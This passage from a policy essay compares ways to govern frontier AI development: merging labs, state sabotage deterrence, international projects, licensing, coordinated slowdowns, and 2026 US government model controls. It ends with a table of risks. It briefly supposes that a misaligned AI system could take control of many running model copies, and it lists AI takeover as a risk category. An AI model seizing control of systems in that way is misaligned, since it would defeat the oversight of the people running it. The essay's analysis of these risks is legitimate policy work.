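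Another commenter thought Forethought had missed the most important consideration, that merging would probably slow AI progress a great deal. The Manhattan Project centralised work on the bomb and sped it up, but the commenter argued that this was because almost nobody in the West had been doing that work before. The commenter thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison, since many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s and progress became very slow after the field centralised. Someone else replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard.

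If merging slowed progress, that would be an advantage to people who want more time for safety and a drawback to people who fear losing to China. We can't tell from the fusion example whether merging would slow progress or speed it up. A related suggestion is to compare projects at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. For example, if a single project would reach a dangerous capability two years earlier than separate companies, its better security might not make up for the two lost years of preparation.

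Some commenters who saw advantages in a merger opposed one in the near future because they expected the US government to put someone in charge who did not take the dangers seriously. With several companies, a careless leader would compromise only one of them, though one may be enough to cause a disaster.

Forethought disagrees with people who think a merger is coming anyway and that the sensible course is to design a good one. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned $250 billion and cost $100 billion to build, two companies could split the market and both make money. A leader's growing advantage doesn't have to end in a monopoly either, because regulators could make the leader sell access cheaply, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

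### Why a bid for dominance may provoke sabotage

Forethought treats China's reaction as one uncertainty among many, but it is the main objection to a national project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they don't expect China to wait while America builds it.

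They reason that China would be in danger whether the Americans lost control of a superintelligence, which could then threaten everyone, or kept control of it and could dictate terms to China. China would therefore have a motive to disable the project before it finished. This resembles Goldstein's point that a country may attack when it expects its position to get worse.

China could sabotage a rival's AI project in several ways. Spies could identify targets, and insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. If that failed, China could attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that underground ones could take three to five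 times as long to build.

They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. They believe it already describes relations between the great powers, and that it could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. To make the standoff safer, they want states to explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. Inspectors could help a rival tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary chatbot service.

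Threats between states wouldn't stop terrorists, who are less predictable and have less to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and chips could report their location and shut down if smugglers moved them. Developers would guard their model weights and stop customers from using models to make weapons. The great powers could cooperate on these measures even while threatening each other's projects, because none of them wants terrorists to have such models. Hendrycks and colleagues call the third part of their strategy competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips at home.

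The case against an open bid for world domination is convincing, but it is less clear that deterrence would work. AI research is harder to detect than the use of a nuclear weapon because it can run on the same chips that serve customers, and outsiders already know little about the leading companies' unreleased models. A rival might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake and start a war.

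The threat of sabotage is also a weaker argument for keeping several companies than it first appears. China might fear three American companies near superintelligence as much as one national project, and would probably find them harder to disable, since it would have to stop all three. Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning counts against any American sprint for dominance, whether or not the companies merge.

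### An international project or several licensed developers

An international project would remove the rival that a national one provokes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, and compare them with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in the idea than in a national project.

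If every major country joined a single AI project, there would be no rival left to race. But this would also concentrate AI capability more than any other arrangement, and people outside the project would have no comparable AI. Their protection would come from the members' distrust of one another, which might also make the project impossible to run. One commenter on Forethought's analysis preferred an idea from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition develops several AGIs in step, each on its own computers. Countries could then coordinate their pace without putting all their trust in one system.

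Countries could agree to stop building superintelligence instead of building it together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of such a treaty. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and industry and financial markets would suffer, but argues that racing is even riskier. In June 2026, OpenAI called for a looser arrangement, in which an international organisation could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

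Licensing would keep several developers but make them follow common rules. Forethought suggests that developers could need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable AI. In another Forethought design, a single project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. One safety team could then check every system at its source, but any flaw it missed would reach every company.

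Dario Amodei proposed the most detailed recent version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to place outside evaluators inside each company. The law would also limit how quickly AI can take over the work of improving AI, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

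The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is asking everyone to do much more than it will do alone. The race model would predict this, because a company that takes extra precautions by itself falls behind. A rule that binds every competitor leaves their relative positions unchanged, so licensing can give much of the safety benefit of a merger, as long as the regulator is competent and the rules reach everyone who could win the race.

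Licences also give power to whoever grants them. A government could approve only companies that did what it wanted, and large developers could persuade it to set rules that small ones can't afford to follow. Published standards and a right to appeal in court would help, though courts are slow compared with AI development.

### Slowing together

By July 2026 many people inside the leading companies wanted at least the option of slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that automated AI research could push progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

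The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signatories and said they did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of current AI development, thought this far too soft. In a reply included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately.

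By the same post's rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of publication, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI division. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Senior researchers were heavily represented among the signers, so the statement is good evidence that informed people are worried, though most employees did not sign.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why the companies want outside help. Everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two actors who each receive a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off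 if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because even the winner of a race faces the risks of misaligned AI, preventive war and other catastrophes. Suppose these risks reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country would then do best to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. If so, the main obstacle is trust, which inspections could help build.

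In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary halt because armies want the most dangerous capabilities and nobody could check whether rivals had stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for research into this verification problem. The threat of sabotage could also help verification, since it gives governments more reason to let inspectors in.

American companies would have trouble agreeing to slow down on their own even if they trusted one another. Competition law restricts deals between rivals, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Investors are another obstacle. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warned in September that competing incentives could make a slowdown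 unlikely.

The most common doubt about slowing down is that China would catch up. If the leader is three months ahead and works at half speed for six months, a rival at full speed will draw level. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

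Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times more AI computing power than China, which would take China years to match. If American companies used less of it for research but kept running their existing models, they could lose their lead in ability and still run about nine times as many copies. That should reassure someone worried about military or economic competition, but less so someone worried about a misaligned system, which might control many of those copies.

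A domestic slowdown may still be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. Lifland wants America to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

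They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and nobody has good evidence on that. However, slowing the leader has an advantage over open release because it narrows the gap between the strongest AI system and its rivals without giving criminals a new model.

### Government control without a merger

In 2026 the US government gained much of the control that a merger would give it, while the AI companies stayed separate. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the best models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes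 the result as licensing in practice.

Nolan reports that officials decided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of the restricted Anthropic models, so the company had to delay the full release and divide access into tiers. Nolan adds that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

These interventions left development spread across several companies but concentrated control over who could use their models. They also did little to slow the race, because a company waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next and use the unreleased model in its own research. During the wait, the developer and the government have access that customers and independent researchers lack. The interventions therefore concentrate some power, as a merger would, without providing a merger's main safety benefit.

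The government was much gentler on September 29, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, companies have few fixed rules, but officials can withdraw a model, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

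### How the policies compare

The table compares each policy with the situation in late 2026, when several companies compete under mostly voluntary rules. Entries marked "E" rest on at least some observed evidence, and entries marked "A" rest on argument.

Only three entries have an E. The evidence on defenders-first access comes from Project Glasswing, and that on open weights in hacking from the autumn's attacks and Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in. The evidence on government approval comes from the break-in itself. One of the OpenAI models involved was an internal prototype the company never planned to release, so a check before release would not have covered it.

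| Policy | Misuse by outsiders | AI takeover | Human power grab | Accidents caused by racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Lower (A) | Unclear (A) | Higher (A) | Lower at home, unclear with China (A) |
| One international project | Lower (A) | Unclear (A) | Unclear (A) | Lower (A) |
| Several licensed developers | Lower (A) | Lower (A) | Unclear (A) | Lower (A) |
| Coordinated slowing | Lower (A) | Lower (A) | Unclear (A) | Lower (A) |
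| Deterrence with nonproliferation | Lower (A) | Lower if rivals act in time (A) | Lower between states (A) | Unclear (A) |
| Government approval before release | Lower (A) | Little change (E) | Higher (A) | Little change (A) |
| Defenders-first access | Lower where repairs are fast (E) | Little change (A) | Slightly higher (A) | Little change (A) |
| Open weights | Mixed in hacking (E), higher in biology (A) | Unclear (A) | Slightly lower (A) | Higher (A) |
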